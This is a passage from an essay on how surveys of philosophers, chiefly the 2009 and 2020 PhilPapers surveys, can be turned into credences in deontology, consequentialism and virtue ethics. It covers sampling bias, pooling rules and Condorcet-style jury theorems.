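A classical utilitarian sees no basic difference between the cases, since both offer one death in place of five. Pushing is the answer outsiders most often associate with consequentialism, but only 382 people chose it, while 532 supported consequentialism. So at least 150 of the 532, or 28%, did not choose to push, even on the unlikely assumption that everyone who did was a consequentialist. Some of them may have been undecided, or may have thought that a policy of pushing people off bridges would have bad effects in the long run.

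Willingness to switch the trolley is even weaker evidence of a person's theory. At least 569 of the 1,101 people who would switch did not support consequentialism. Leaving out "other" answers, 67% or 84% of those who would not push the man would still switch the trolley, depending on which case they saw first. Many deontologists defend this pair of answers by distinguishing between using someone's death as a means and causing it as a side effect. A rule consequentialist or a virtue ethicist could give the same pair for other reasons.

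The labels predict some answers, though imperfectly. The correlation between supporting consequentialism and choosing to push is 0.42, so a simple linear model can predict about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in one set of answers from the other.

The correlations are slightly higher for a question about practical reason, which offered the answers Aristotelian, Humean and Kantian. Roughly, Humeans think that a person's reasons for action depend on their desires, Kantians think that reason itself can require an act whatever the person wants, and Aristotelians connect reasons to what it is for a human being to live well. The correlation is 0.50 between the Aristotelian view and virtue ethics, 0.50 between the Kantian view and deontology, and 0.49 between the Humean view and consequentialism.

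These figures count against the most pessimistic reading of Nussbaum. If "virtue ethics" were only a name for an interest in character, which people of any school can have, it should not correlate so strongly with one particular view of practical reason. But a correlation of 0.5 still leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The totals also don't always match well. Deontology had 32.1% support, but only 18.9% of those who answered the practical reason question took the Kantian side.

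Unclear labels don't explain all of this gap. The views in each pair are historically linked, but the links are not logically necessary. Sidgwick, for example, was a utilitarian but not a Humean about practical reason, because he thought that reason itself requires us to care about everyone's good. Even if everyone had understood every label perfectly, the correlations would have been well below 1.

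The correlations may also be somewhat higher than they would be for the profession as a whole. Bourget and Chalmers scored each answer from −2 for rejection to 2 for acceptance, and treated someone who chose a single answer as rejecting or leaning against the others. They left out people who gave "other" answers that were not neutral, so the correlations exclude philosophers who wrote in pluralism, and the labels fit such philosophers worst.

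### What a better question would ask

Unclear labels can still carry information. People disagree about what "left-wing" means, and many who call themselves left-wing disagree about taxes, but the label still helps predict how they will vote. If the survey's labels meant nothing, their correlations with answers to other questions would be close to zero. The strongest correlation among the survey's main answers is only 0.72, between belief in God and the view that design explains why the universe is fit for life, so 0.42 and 0.50 are respectable.

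The survey shows that virtue ethics is not a fringe view and that consequentialists are not rare among philosophers, because each label attracts a good deal of support however one counts the answers. But the survey is insufficient for someone who needs a credence in a theory specific enough to give a verdict.

A better question could name more specific theories. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), a planning document for the second survey, lists questions that the organisers considered or that others suggested, including a version with 11 options. That version has three forms of consequentialism (two that assess each act by its outcome and one that assesses rules) and several forms of virtue ethics. It also separates Kantianism from contractualism and from Ross's view, and has an option for people who reject moral theory.

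That question would have shown how much support each form of consequentialism has, and would have given Ross's followers and the contractualists their own options. But the organisers wanted questions that at least half of the target group would be familiar with, and "recursive virtue ethics", one of the 11 options, may have been too obscure. Keeping the 2009 wording also allowed them to compare the two surveys. The best compromise might have been to make the longer question one of the 60 that only some respondents had to answer.

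Another approach is to ask for more verdicts. Exclusive and exhaustive options are much easier to write for verdicts than for theories, because anyone who thinks that acts can be right or wrong must think that pushing the man is required, optional or forbidden. But in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, both cases end with "what ought one do?", which leaves no obvious answer for someone who thinks that one may push but need not. That may partly explain why 22.0% of the answers on the footbridge case fell under "other".

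Verdicts on particular cases would be useful for rules such as My Favourite Option, which requires only the probability that each act is permissible. They are less useful for unfamiliar decisions, since a view about trolley cases does not settle how much to give to charity. Questions about the principles behind the verdicts would help with those decisions. The planning document lists two such questions that the organisers did not use: whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, and whether the doctrine of double effect is true. That doctrine treats intended harm as harder to justify than merely foreseen harm.

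The most direct approach would be to ask for probabilities, by having each respondent divide 100 points among several specific theories and "none of these". Someone torn between two theories would split the points between them, while someone with a mixed theory would put most of the points on that theory, so the survey could distinguish them. Averaging the answers would give the mean credence in each theory. Dividing points would be more work for respondents, though, and many philosophers may have no precise credences to report. The theories would also need to be well defined, because a probability of 0.4 for "virtue ethics" is no clearer than a vote for it if nobody knows which view the respondent had in mind.

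## Who was asked, who answered and who becomes a philosopher

The respondents to the PhilPapers surveys are not a random sample of everyone who has thought hard about ethics. Only some of those people become professional philosophers, Bourget and Chalmers invited only some philosophers, and only some of those invited replied. Bourget and Chalmers could describe their invitation list and, in 2020, partly correct for uneven replies, but they could not correct for who enters the profession. That selection may matter most to anyone who wants to use the results as evidence of which moral theory is true.

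### The people invited

In the six English-speaking countries, the 2020 survey invited only regular faculty, which left out graduate students, most temporary teachers and philosophers who work outside universities. Elsewhere, it invited only philosophers who had published in English, which left out, for example, a philosopher in Bogotá who writes only in Spanish. Bourget and Chalmers had too little information about such philosophers to include them, and most of the survey's questions come from English-language traditions anyway.

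Of the 1,785 respondents, 1,004 (56%) worked in the United States, 203 in the United Kingdom and 123 in Canada. About 80% described their tradition as analytic and 6% as continental. When asked which dead philosophers they identified with, 238 people named Aristotle and 188 named Kant, but only seven named Confucius and six named the Buddha. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge a strong analytic and English-language bias in both the population and the questions.

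The large American share of respondents probably makes some difference to the results on normative ethics. The correlation between working in the United States and supporting consequentialism is −0.13. This accounts for less than 2% of the variation in answers, but if support is treated as a yes or no, it corresponds to a gap of about 12 points. Roughly 25% of respondents in the United States support consequentialism, compared with 37% of those elsewhere. If only a quarter of respondents had worked in the United States, support for consequentialism would have been about 34% instead of 31%.

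That estimate only covers changes in the mix of people who were on the list, so it doesn't account for people who weren't, such as philosophers who publish only in Chinese. Those philosophers might be more sympathetic to virtue ethics, since many scholars read Confucius as a virtue ethicist of some kind, or they might find all three options foreign.

A narrow list is fine for learning what English-publishing philosophers think, but it is more of a problem for someone who wants evidence about morality. Philosophers from one tradition have read many of the same books and had many of the same teachers, so their answers are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

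### The people who replied

To see how the people who completed the 2020 survey differed from those who did not, Bourget and Chalmers divided each group's share of the respondents by its share of the target population. A ratio of 1 means a group replied at the average rate. They inferred people's specializations from publications and guessed their gender from first names.

| Group | Ratio |
|---|---|
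| Metaphysics and epistemology | 1.54 |
| Science, logic and mathematics | 0.93 |
| Value theory | 0.89 |
| History of philosophy | 0.73 |
| Philosophical traditions | 0.51 |
| Men | 1.12 |
| Women | 0.77 |

The overall response rate was 23%, so these ratios imply that about 36% of metaphysicians and epistemologists replied, but only about 12% of those who work mainly on particular traditions, such as Asian or continental philosophy. Value theory includes ethics, so the philosophers whose work is closest to the question about moral theories were slightly underrepresented.

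Bourget and Chalmers corrected for this by giving more weight to respondents from groups that replied less often. If gender were the only problem, for instance, each woman's answer would count about 1.3 times (1 divided by 0.77) and each man's about 0.9 times. They adjusted for gender and specialization together, with these results for normative ethics:

| Theory | Before correction (%) | After correction (%) |
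|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 31.3 | 30.8 |
| Consequentialism | 29.8 | 28.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 36.1 | 38.3 |

These are inclusive figures, with people who skipped the question kept in the total.

Support for each theory changes by no more than about two points, and the order stays the same. Virtue ethics gains the most, probably because historians of philosophy were less likely to reply. Support for it correlates with specializing in ancient philosophy (0.15) and in medieval and Renaissance philosophy (0.14). Its lead over deontology grows from 4.8 points to 7.5, so the uneven response does not explain why virtue ethics came first.

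Bourget and Chalmers did not correct for region. They judged that region was only weakly related to philosophical views, and they had too few respondents to divide them by region as well as by gender and specialization.

The correction assumes that people who did not reply hold the same views, on average, as people of the same gender and specialization who did. Nobody knows whether that is true. Perhaps philosophers who dislike the labels were more likely to ignore the invitation. Since 77% of the target group did not complete the survey, even a moderate difference would matter. Using the uncorrected figures, virtue ethics and deontology would be tied in the whole group if support for virtue ethics were about six points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents and support for deontology were the same.

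The survey's optional questions have a further problem, because people who chose to answer more than the required 50 were not typical of respondents. This affects the question about moral principles, but not the main question on normative ethics, which everyone saw. Particularism was supported by 28.6% of everyone who saw the question about moral principles, but by 31.0% of those for whom it was one of the required 50. Correcting for gender and specialization raises the second figure to 32.0%. If anything, the headline results slightly understate how many philosophers doubt that morality rests on general principles.

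### The people who become philosophers

Bourget and Chalmers could correct for uneven replies because they had a list of the people who did not reply. Nobody has a list of the people who could have become philosophers but did something else, so reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

Suppose, for example, that students in ethics seminars are equally divided among the three theories, but consequentialists are half as likely as the others to stay in philosophy because many of them take better-paid jobs to give more money away. The profession will then be 20% consequentialist, 40% deontologist and 40% virtue ethicist, even though nobody has changed their mind and the difference has nothing to do with the arguments for any of the theories.

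Selection could also make the profession more reliable. If students who reason badly about ethics tend to drop out, and bad reasoning tends to lead people to false theories, those who remain will favour the true theory more often than the original students did. A survey of the profession could give the same 20%, 40% and 40% in either case.

### Specialists in normative ethics

Philosophers also self-select into specializations. Excluding "other" answers, 48.7% of specialists in normative ethics supported deontology in 2020, compared with 37.2% of non-specialists. Bourget and Chalmers list no significant difference for consequentialism or virtue ethics. Specialists were also more likely to believe in general moral principles (75.9% vs. 58.6%) and to favor turning the trolley (87.8% vs. 82.1%), and less likely to favor pushing the man off the footbridge (24.2% vs. 29.4%).

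Among all respondents who gave an answer other than "other", 45.2% supported virtue ethics and 39.2% supported deontology, with people who supported both included in each figure. Counting only specialists would probably narrow this gap and could put deontology first, so someone who thinks that specialists know best might put more credence in deontology.

Specialists may favour deontology because studying normative ethics persuades people that it is true, or because people who already accept it are more likely to enter the field. If deontologists were roughly one and a half times as likely as other philosophers to choose normative ethics, that alone would produce the whole difference between specialists and non-specialists.

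Philosophy of religion shows why it matters which explanation is right. Theists made up 78% of its specialists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Someone who deferred to specialists on every question would have to conclude that God probably exists. An obvious alternative explanation is that many religious people choose the field because they are religious. If so, their theism came before their expertise, and the 78% mostly reflects who is attracted to the subject.

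The gap is much smaller in normative ethics, and there is a less obvious reason for people with one view to choose the field. It is therefore more plausible there that study changes people's minds. Bourget and Chalmers say there is perhaps a case for giving specialists extra weight where specialization influences people's views and not the other way around. They add that their data do not show the direction of influence, or whether specialist opinion correlates with the truth.

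Asking students for their views before they specialize and again ten years later could help show whether specializing changes people's views or their views influence what they specialize in. The people who took both PhilPapers surveys are not much help, because most of them were already established in 2009. Even if such a study showed that specializing turns people into deontologists, it would not show that they had learned anything, because study can also make people more confident in a false view, as years of studying astrology probably do.

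### Personality, reflection and politics

If people's temperaments influence which theories they accept, the survey results may partly reflect which temperaments are common in philosophy departments. Several studies have looked for links between temperament and the theories people accept.

In *The Psychology of Philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson (2021) gave the 30 questions of the first PhilPapers survey to 314 professional philosophers and also measured their personality, well-being, interest in numbers and life experiences. They found little or no evidence that personality or demographic traits predict philosophical views. Some of the other measures did, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. For example, philosophers with more interest in numbers were more likely to be consequentialists, and those who had used psychedelics or marijuana were more likely to doubt that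 morality is objective.

In a sample of 314, a correlation has to reach about 0.11 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and more than that after a correction for many comparisons. So the study could easily have missed weak links with personality. The links it did find may also be modest. A correlation of 0.2, for example, would account for only 4% of the variation in people's answers.

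In *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (2022), Nick Byrd gave reflection tests to two samples of philosophers and laypeople, with 1,299 participants in total. These tests contain questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who did well on these tests were more likely to be atheists and more likely to accept harming one person to save several in the trolley problem.

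Most of the correlations disappeared when Byrd controlled for factors such as numeracy, personality, philosophical training, age and gender. Those he reports as remaining concern God, proper names and science, not ethics. In a sample of 1,299 people, even a very weak correlation of about 0.05 is statistically significant before such controls. Byrd's findings therefore give little support to the idea that consequentialists are simply the more reflective philosophers.

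Politics may affect who stays in the profession. *Ideological Diversity, Hostility, and Discrimination in Philosophy* (Peters, Honeycutt, De Block and colleagues, 2020) surveyed an international sample of 794 people in philosophy, of whom 75% leaned left, 14% right and 11% were moderates. People across the political spectrum reported hostility toward their views, and a significant minority said they would be willing to discriminate against colleagues on the other side.

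This political imbalance affects the results on normative ethics only to the extent that people on the left and right favour different moral theories. If right-leaning philosophers were ten percentage points less likely than others to support consequentialism, raising their share of the profession from 14% to 40% would lower overall support for it by only 2.6 points. The imbalance matters more for questions about capitalism, for example, where the two sides presumably disagree much more.

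### A survey of bioethicists

Pierson, Gibert, Orszag and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed 824 bioethicists in the United States about their backgrounds, their moral theories and their views on issues including abortion, medical aid in dying and the allocation of scarce resources. Bioethicists are a useful comparison because they too work on moral questions for a living, but many of them trained in medicine, law or theology rather than philosophy.

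According to Samuel Reis-Dennis's commentary *Disrespect for Deontology* (2024), the survey showed that deontology is now the least accepted of the major moral theories among bioethicists. Yet nearly half of the specialists in normative ethics who took a side in the PhilPapers survey supported it. The two surveys differed in their questions and populations, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The American sample in the bioethicists' survey probably does not explain the difference, because philosophers working in the United States are less consequentialist than those elsewhere.

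So deferring to specialists in ethics does not settle how much credence to give deontology, because one first has to decide which specialists to ask. Normative ethicists have spent more time on the arguments for the theories, while bioethicists have seen more of what happens when people apply them to patients. Each group could claim that its own experience matters more, and one cannot tell from the surveys which group is right.

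Pierson and colleagues also found that bioethicists' theories predict their views on particular issues, much as the PhilPapers labels do. Bioethicists' views differed in important ways from those of the American public. That may be because bioethicists know more, but it may also reflect who becomes a bioethicist. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in its summary of the study that the field is less diverse than the US population and even than other academic disciplines.

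### The philosophers who might have existed

In *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014), Nathan Ballantyne argues that thinking about people who could have been working in philosophy, but are not, can lead us to give up our philosophical beliefs. The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2012) reported on a talk in which he gave as examples people who could have done philosophy but chose other professions, and philosophers who died young and could have contributed much more.

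The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Many capable people could easily have become philosophers, or worked as philosophers for longer, but did not.
2. Some of them would have found strong objections to arguments that we now accept.
3. If we know that such objections probably exist, and that we lack them only by accident, we have a reason to doubt our conclusions now.
4. So we should give up many of our philosophical beliefs, or at least hold them less firmly.

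The second step is plausible. Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot, Iris Murdoch and Mary Midgley all studied at Oxford around the time of the Second World War. Midgley later said that they flourished as philosophers because there were fewer men around. Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) introduced the word "consequentialism" and helped to revive virtue ethics, and Foot invented the trolley problem. If Midgley was right, then without the war the PhilPapers surveys might have had different options and different cases. Other options may well be missing today because the people who would have developed them did not become philosophers.

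The third step is right about people who are very confident. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 in utilitarianism but thinks the missing philosophers' arguments are equally likely to lower it to 0.65 or leave it unchanged. Their expected credence after hearing the arguments is 0.8. Their credence should therefore be 0.8 already, because it makes no sense to be more confident now than they expect to be with better information.

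The same reasoning has little force for someone who is already unsure. If their credence in utilitarianism is 0.35, and they think the missing arguments are equally likely to raise it to 0.45 or lower it to 0.25, they should stay at 0.35. They should expect new arguments to change their credence if any turn up, but they don't know in which direction. Ballantyne's argument is therefore a good reason not to be certain of any moral theory, but it gives someone whose credences are already spread across several theories little reason to change them.

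Anyone relying on the survey also needs to know whether the missing philosophers would have voted differently. Adding more philosophers like the actual ones would probably have changed the shares very little. Eleven years of turnover in the leading departments barely changed the results, whereas adding other departments put virtue ethics first. This suggests that the important absences are of people from different backgrounds, who would have brought different views.

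Ballantyne's argument gives us less reason to doubt well-tested claims in physics than to doubt moral theories, even though there are also physicists who might have existed. Those physicists would mostly have run similar experiments and got similar results, so we have good reason to expect them to agree with actual physicists on such claims. We have no such reason to expect agreement about moral theory from philosophers who might have existed, because actual philosophers disagree about it.

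### Whether a cause discredits a belief

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a well-known example of an accidental influence in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He studied at Oxford and accepted the analytic–synthetic distinction, while most of his generation who studied at Harvard rejected it. He thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, because studying at Oxford is not a reason to think the distinction is sound.

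But true beliefs have causes too. Someone who believes Pythagoras' theorem because she went to a good school might not have believed it if she had grown up somewhere without schools. Her belief is still reliable, because good schools teach geometry through proofs. To discredit a belief by pointing to an influence on it, one has to show that the influence would have pushed the person the same way whether or not the belief was true.

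Consequentialism is correlated with an interest in numbers, but this correlation cannot show by itself that consequentialists are unreliable, because it would be the same whether the theory is true or false. If the theory is true, people who like numbers may find it easier to see that the number of people an act helps or harms is what matters. If it is false, they may be too quick to treat moral questions as sums. In geometry we could settle the matter by checking the proofs, but we have no comparably independent way to check a moral theory.

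This defends philosophers against one charge of unreliability, but it does not show that they are reliable, which the argument from surveys still requires.

Some influences on philosophers' views seem to have nothing to do with the truth. A student might become a Kantian because the only department that admitted her was full of Kantians, and its decision to admit her had no connection with whether Kant was right. Still, her teachers will have given her arguments as well as an example to follow, and she may be able to tell good arguments from bad ones.

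Influences of this kind do not always make a survey worthless. For example, half of all philosophers might adopt their teachers' theory, with the teachers evenly divided among three theories, one of which is true. If the other half think for themselves, and 40% of them choose the true theory while 30% choose each of the others, the true theory gets 36.7% of the total vote and each of the others gets 31.7%. The true theory still comes first, but with half the lead it has among the independent thinkers.

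A false theory can get the most votes if the teachers lean toward it. If 45% of them favour it and the rest are evenly divided between the other two theories, it gets 37.5% of the total vote and the true theory gets 33.8%. In the 2020 survey, fewer than seven points separated the most popular of the three theories from the least popular, so a bias of this size could have decided which one came first.

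## Turning counts of philosophers into credences

A survey shows how many philosophers favour each moral theory, but rules for acting under moral uncertainty use probabilities that the theories are true. The simplest way to convert these counts into probabilities is the headcount rule, under which one's credence in a theory should equal the share of respondents who favour it.

To apply the rule, one can leave out everyone under "other" and divide the number of people who support only a given theory by the total for all three theories. In 2009, 630 people supported exactly one theory, which gives credences of 0.38 in deontology, 0.35 in consequentialism and 0.27 in virtue ethics. In 2020, 1,152 people did, which gives 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38. Someone who followed the rule in both years would have raised their credence in virtue ethics by 11 percentage points, mostly because the second survey covered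 more departments. The 2020 answers from comparable departments give 0.36, 0.34 and 0.29.

### What to do with "other"

Leaving out "other" removes a third of the 2020 respondents, but several methods include some or all of them. The table applies four methods to PhilPeople's 2020 totals. Splitting a combined answer means counting someone who supports two theories as half a supporter of each, and someone who supports all three as a third of a supporter of each.

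| Method | Deontology | Consequentialism | Virtue ethics | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out all "other" answers | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | – |
| Treat all "other" answers as a fourth view | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Split combined answers, keep the rest as a fourth view | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Split combined answers, leave out the rest | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 | – |

The second method is clearly wrong, because it counts 273 people who support at least two of the theories as if they supported none. The third is the easiest to defend, but its last column combines different kinds of respondents. A pluralist who wrote in an alternative view supports a fourth theory. An undecided respondent does not, and should perhaps count as a third of a supporter of each named theory. Someone who finds the question too unclear has given no opinion about any of the theories.

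The last column matters less for calculating expected choiceworthiness than for estimating how likely a particular theory is to be true. The credence of 0.18 in "none of these" can be included in the calculation only if that answer gives each option a score, and nobody can score a mixture of pluralism, particularism and indecision. Leaving that credence out of the sum ranks the options in the same order as the fourth method, because multiplying every credence by the same number does not change the order of the totals. But someone who wants to know how likely virtue ethics is to be true should not give it a credence of 0.38 merely because the survey offered three named answers.

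### Headcounts and mean credences

The headcount rule also ignores how strongly people favour their chosen theory, and no treatment of "other" can fix this.

Suppose 60 of 100 philosophers lean toward theory A, with credences of 0.4 in A and 0.3 in each of theories B and C, while the other 40 are certain of B. The headcount rule gives A a credence of 0.6 and B 0.4, and it gives C zero because nobody favours it. But the mean credences across all 100 philosophers are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in A, 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58 in B and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 in C.

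Nobody knows the mean credences behind the PhilPapers results, and the counts alone hardly constrain them. If one of the three theories is true and respondents favour the theory in which they have the most credence, a supporter of virtue ethics could have a credence in it of anything from just over a third to 1, and everyone else could have anything from 0 to just under a half. Since 38% of the 2020 respondents supported virtue ethics, the mean credence in it across all respondents could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.69.

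Separating respondents who accept a theory from those who only lean toward it narrows this range, but requires guessing what credences the two answers express. If accepting a theory means a credence of 0.8 in it and 0.1 in each of the others, and leaning toward it means 0.5 and 0.25, the 2009 answers give mean credences of 0.36 in deontology, 0.35 in consequentialism and 0.30 in virtue ethics. The headcount gives 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27. The mean credences are closer together because most supporters were only leaning. The correction is small here because the three theories had similar proportions of firm and tentative supporters. It would be large if one theory had mostly firm supporters and another mostly tentative ones, as in the example of the 100 philosophers.

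PhilPeople publishes weighted scores that look like ready-made credences. For each theory, a respondent counts as 1 if they accept it, 0.75 if they lean toward it, 0.5 if they give a neutral answer such as "agnostic", 0.25 if they lean toward a different theory, and 0 if they reject it. A theory's score is the average of these values, multiplied by 100, over everyone who gave a neutral answer or supported exactly one theory.

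On a question with two options, one could read the scores as rough credences, because each person's scores add up to 1. With three options, they may not. Someone who accepts one theory and rejects the others contributes 1, but someone who leans toward deontology contributes 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25, and an agnostic contributes 1.5. Undecided people therefore add more to the totals than convinced ones. Without the neutral answers, the 2009 responses give scores of about 0.42, 0.40 and 0.33, which add up to 1.16. Dividing by that total gives 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29, almost the same as the guess above. PhilPeople uses the scores to compare 2009 with 2020, and they work better for that than as probabilities.

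### Linear and geometric pooling

If philosophers did report their credences, there would still be a choice about how to combine them. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average, so the result is the mean credence. Geometric pooling multiplies the n people's credences in each theory together, takes the nth root, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

Linear: P(T) = (p₁(T) + … + pₙ(T)) / n

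Geometric: P(T) ∝ (p₁(T) × … × pₙ(T))^(1/n)

In the example with 100 philosophers, geometric pooling gives B a credence of 1, because the 40 people who are certain of B have a credence of 0 in the other theories, and a single 0 makes the whole product 0. One such person would be enough. If the 40 are slightly less sure, with 0.96 in B and 0.02 in each of the others, geometric pooling gives 0.17 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.15 for C, while linear pooling gives 0.25, 0.56 and 0.19. Geometric pooling still gives more influence to people who are nearly certain that a theory is false than linear pooling does.

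An advantage of geometric pooling is that people get the same result whether they learn something before or after combining their credences. Suppose two people have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in a theory, and both come across an argument that they think is four times as likely to exist if the theory is true as if it is false. If they update separately, they should move to about 0.97 and 0.31, which average 0.64. If they average first, they start at 0.5 and the argument moves them to 0.8. With geometric pooling, they reach 0.8 in either order.

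Linear pooling has a different advantage, which is that dividing consequentialism into two versions cannot change its total credence, as it can under geometric pooling. Each philosopher's credences in the two versions add up to their credence in consequentialism, and averaging preserves that sum. This seems a good reason to prefer linear pooling for moral theories, which philosophers can divide as finely as they like. Linear pooling also seems preferable because geometric pooling gives a theory zero credence if even one philosopher does.

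The headcount rule is a linear pool, equivalent to averaging respondents' credences on the assumption that each is certain of the theory they favour. In 2009, 63% of those who supported a single theory only leaned toward it, so the assumption is false for most of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a result about averaging estimates that gives no support to linear pooling of credences in moral theories. If a group's estimates of a quantity, such as inflation, are independent, follow the same distribution and are correct on average, the mean estimate approaches the true value as the group grows. But a moral theory is either true or false, so the true value is 1 or 0. Since a credence cannot exceed 1, philosophers' credences in the true theory could be correct on average only if every one of them were certain of it.

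Both methods also don't account for whether philosophers have independent evidence. If every philosopher has a credence of 0.36 in virtue ethics, both give 0.36, whether there are three philosophers or three thousand. That is reasonable if they have all read the same arguments and weighed them in the same way. But if each had separate evidence that pointed slightly toward virtue ethics, the combined evidence would point toward it strongly, and the pooled credence should be much higher than anyone's own.

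### Answers as evidence

Another approach is to treat each philosopher's answer as a piece of evidence, in the way a doctor treats a test result. Bayes' rule states how to do this. To compare two theories, take the odds one gave them before seeing the answers and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of those answers if the first theory is true divided by their probability if the second is:

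odds after = odds before × P(answers | first theory) / P(answers | second theory)

Turning counts into credences requires an assumption about how philosophers' answers depend on the truth. Suppose that each of the 1,152 people who chose a single theory in 2020 had a probability of 0.36 of favouring the true theory, which we can call their reliability, and a probability of 0.32 of favouring each of the two false theories. They would then be only slightly more reliable than someone choosing at random, who would favour each theory with a probability of 0.33. The reliability figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliable philosophers are.

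One vote for virtue ethics then multiplies the odds of virtue ethics against consequentialism by 0.36/0.32 = 1.125, and one vote for consequentialism divides them by 1.125. A vote for deontology does not change them, because it is equally likely whichever of the two theories is true. If the answers are independent, 436 votes for virtue ethics and 373 for consequentialism multiply the odds by 1.125 to the power 63 (436 − 373), or about 1,670.

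The odds against deontology are even longer, at about 57,000 to 1. Someone who began with equal credences in the three theories should end with a credence of 0.9994 in virtue ethics, whereas the headcount rule gave 0.38 from the same answers.

In the 2009 survey, deontology led consequentialism by 21 and virtue ethics by 72. By the same calculation, those leads give odds of about 12 to 1 and about 4,800 to 1, so that survey alone would have supported a credence of 0.92 in deontology and 0.0002 in virtue ethics. The moral truth presumably did not change between the surveys, so at least one of the near-certainties they produce is badly mistaken, and so is at least one of the assumptions behind the calculation.

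The low reliability is probably not the mistake. Whichever theory is true, at most 38% of these respondents favoured it. With 1,152 independent answers, chance would typically move that share by only about 1.5 percentage points, so a reliability of 0.45 would make the actual result extremely unlikely.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem in 1785, about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. The theorem assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to get the right answer, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 people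 is right about 74% of the time, and the majority in a group of 10,001 about 98% of the time.

The members' judgements are like tosses of a coin slightly biased toward the truth. A few tosses are weak evidence of which way the coin is biased, but after enough tosses, the side that has come up more often is almost certainly the one it is biased toward.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem in 2001 to votes among any finite number of options, in which the option with the most votes wins. Voters only have to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular incorrect one, so philosophers choosing among three moral theories don't have to be right more than half the time, which few could claim to be. If 1,152 independent respondents each had a 0.36 chance of choosing the true theory and a 0.32 chance of choosing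 each of the other two, the true theory would come first roughly 91% of the time.

Condorcet's model also conflicts with the headcount rule over which figure in the results matters. In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, List (2004) discusses a formula of Condorcet's for the two-option case, on which the probability that the majority is right depends on the jurors' competence and the difference between the two sides' votes, not on the jury's size or the proportion who voted with the majority. In the comparison between virtue ethics and consequentialism above, a lead of 63 therefore gives odds of 1,670 to 1 whether the votes are 436 to 373 or 10,063 to 10,000, though the headcount rule would put the two theories almost level in the second case. In *What is special about the proportion?*, List concludes that in the classical model the proportion is not a significant sign of how reliable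 a decision is. If the classical model fitted philosophers, the shares in the PhilPapers tables would be the wrong figures to use.

The theorem requires that there be a correct answer. Even a moral truth that people in some sense construct would meet this condition, as long as its content doesn't depend on the vote. Error theorists would still say that the condition fails.

### Unknown reliability and uneven mistakes

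In Condorcet's model, the voters' competence is known. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, instead start with a range of possible levels of competence and use the vote to update the probability of each. The probability that the majority is right then depends on the size of the jury as well as the margin.

One could reasonably worry that philosophers' reliability is below chance. Perhaps the features that make a theory attractive to clever people, such as elegance, are more common among false theories. Suppose someone thinks respondents' reliability is equally likely to be 0.36 or 0.30, with the remaining answers split equally between the two false theories in each case. If they start with equal credences in the three theories and still treat the answers as independent, they should end with about 0.73 in virtue ethics, 0.27 in deontology and 0.003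 in consequentialism.

Deontology does well because it was the least popular theory, which makes it the best candidate if philosophers tend to be wrong. Consequentialism, in the middle, fits poorly whether they tend to be right or wrong. I doubt anyone would accept these figures as their own credences, but they show that a poll can support the most popular theory only to the extent that one already thinks the respondents are better than chance at identifying the true theory.

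The model also assumes that the false theories are equally tempting. List notes that his results about the margin can be rejected if jurors' competence depends on which answer is true. Virtue ethics is probably an exception to the model's assumption, since some respondents seem to have taken the label to mean only an interest in character and would have chosen it whether or not it is the true account of right action.

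Suppose that if virtue ethics were true, it would get 41% of the votes and consequentialism 30%, and that if consequentialism were true, virtue ethics would get 37% and consequentialism 34%. Deontology would get 29% in both cases. The actual shares were 37.8% for virtue ethics and 32.4% for consequentialism. Virtue ethics won, but by less than we should expect if it were true, and if the answers were independent, the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of consequentialism. Anyone who uses the vote as evidence has to compare each theory's share with the share it would have had if it were false. Nobody knows those shares, and the headcount rule doesn't use them.

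### Correlated answers

The odds of 1,670 to 1 depend most on the assumption that respondents' answers were independent. Filling in the survey separately does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar mistake about voters. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but voters can still make the same errors if their votes have common causes, such as shared evidence. Philosophers' answers can also have common causes, such as shared teachers and reading lists.

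Philosophers deciding between consequentialism and deontology mostly consider the same evidence, because the main arguments and the cases about trolleys and promises are available to everyone. Each additional philosopher is therefore like another doctor reading the same patient's scan, who adds an interpretation but no new information. A doctor who ran a separate test for the virus would add new information, although even separate tests will all be wrong if something about the patient's body distorts every result. Asking a thousand more philosophers can show how people tend to interpret the arguments, but it cannot correct for a misleading set of arguments.

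A natural repair is to require only that voters' answers be independent given their common causes. If everyone has read the same ten arguments, then once we account for that, one person's answer may give no further evidence about another's. But the theorem also requires that each voter be more likely to be right than wrong, and this would now have to hold for every set of arguments that philosophers might have had, including misleading ones. That is hard to believe, because even generally reliable people are not usually right when their evidence is misleading.

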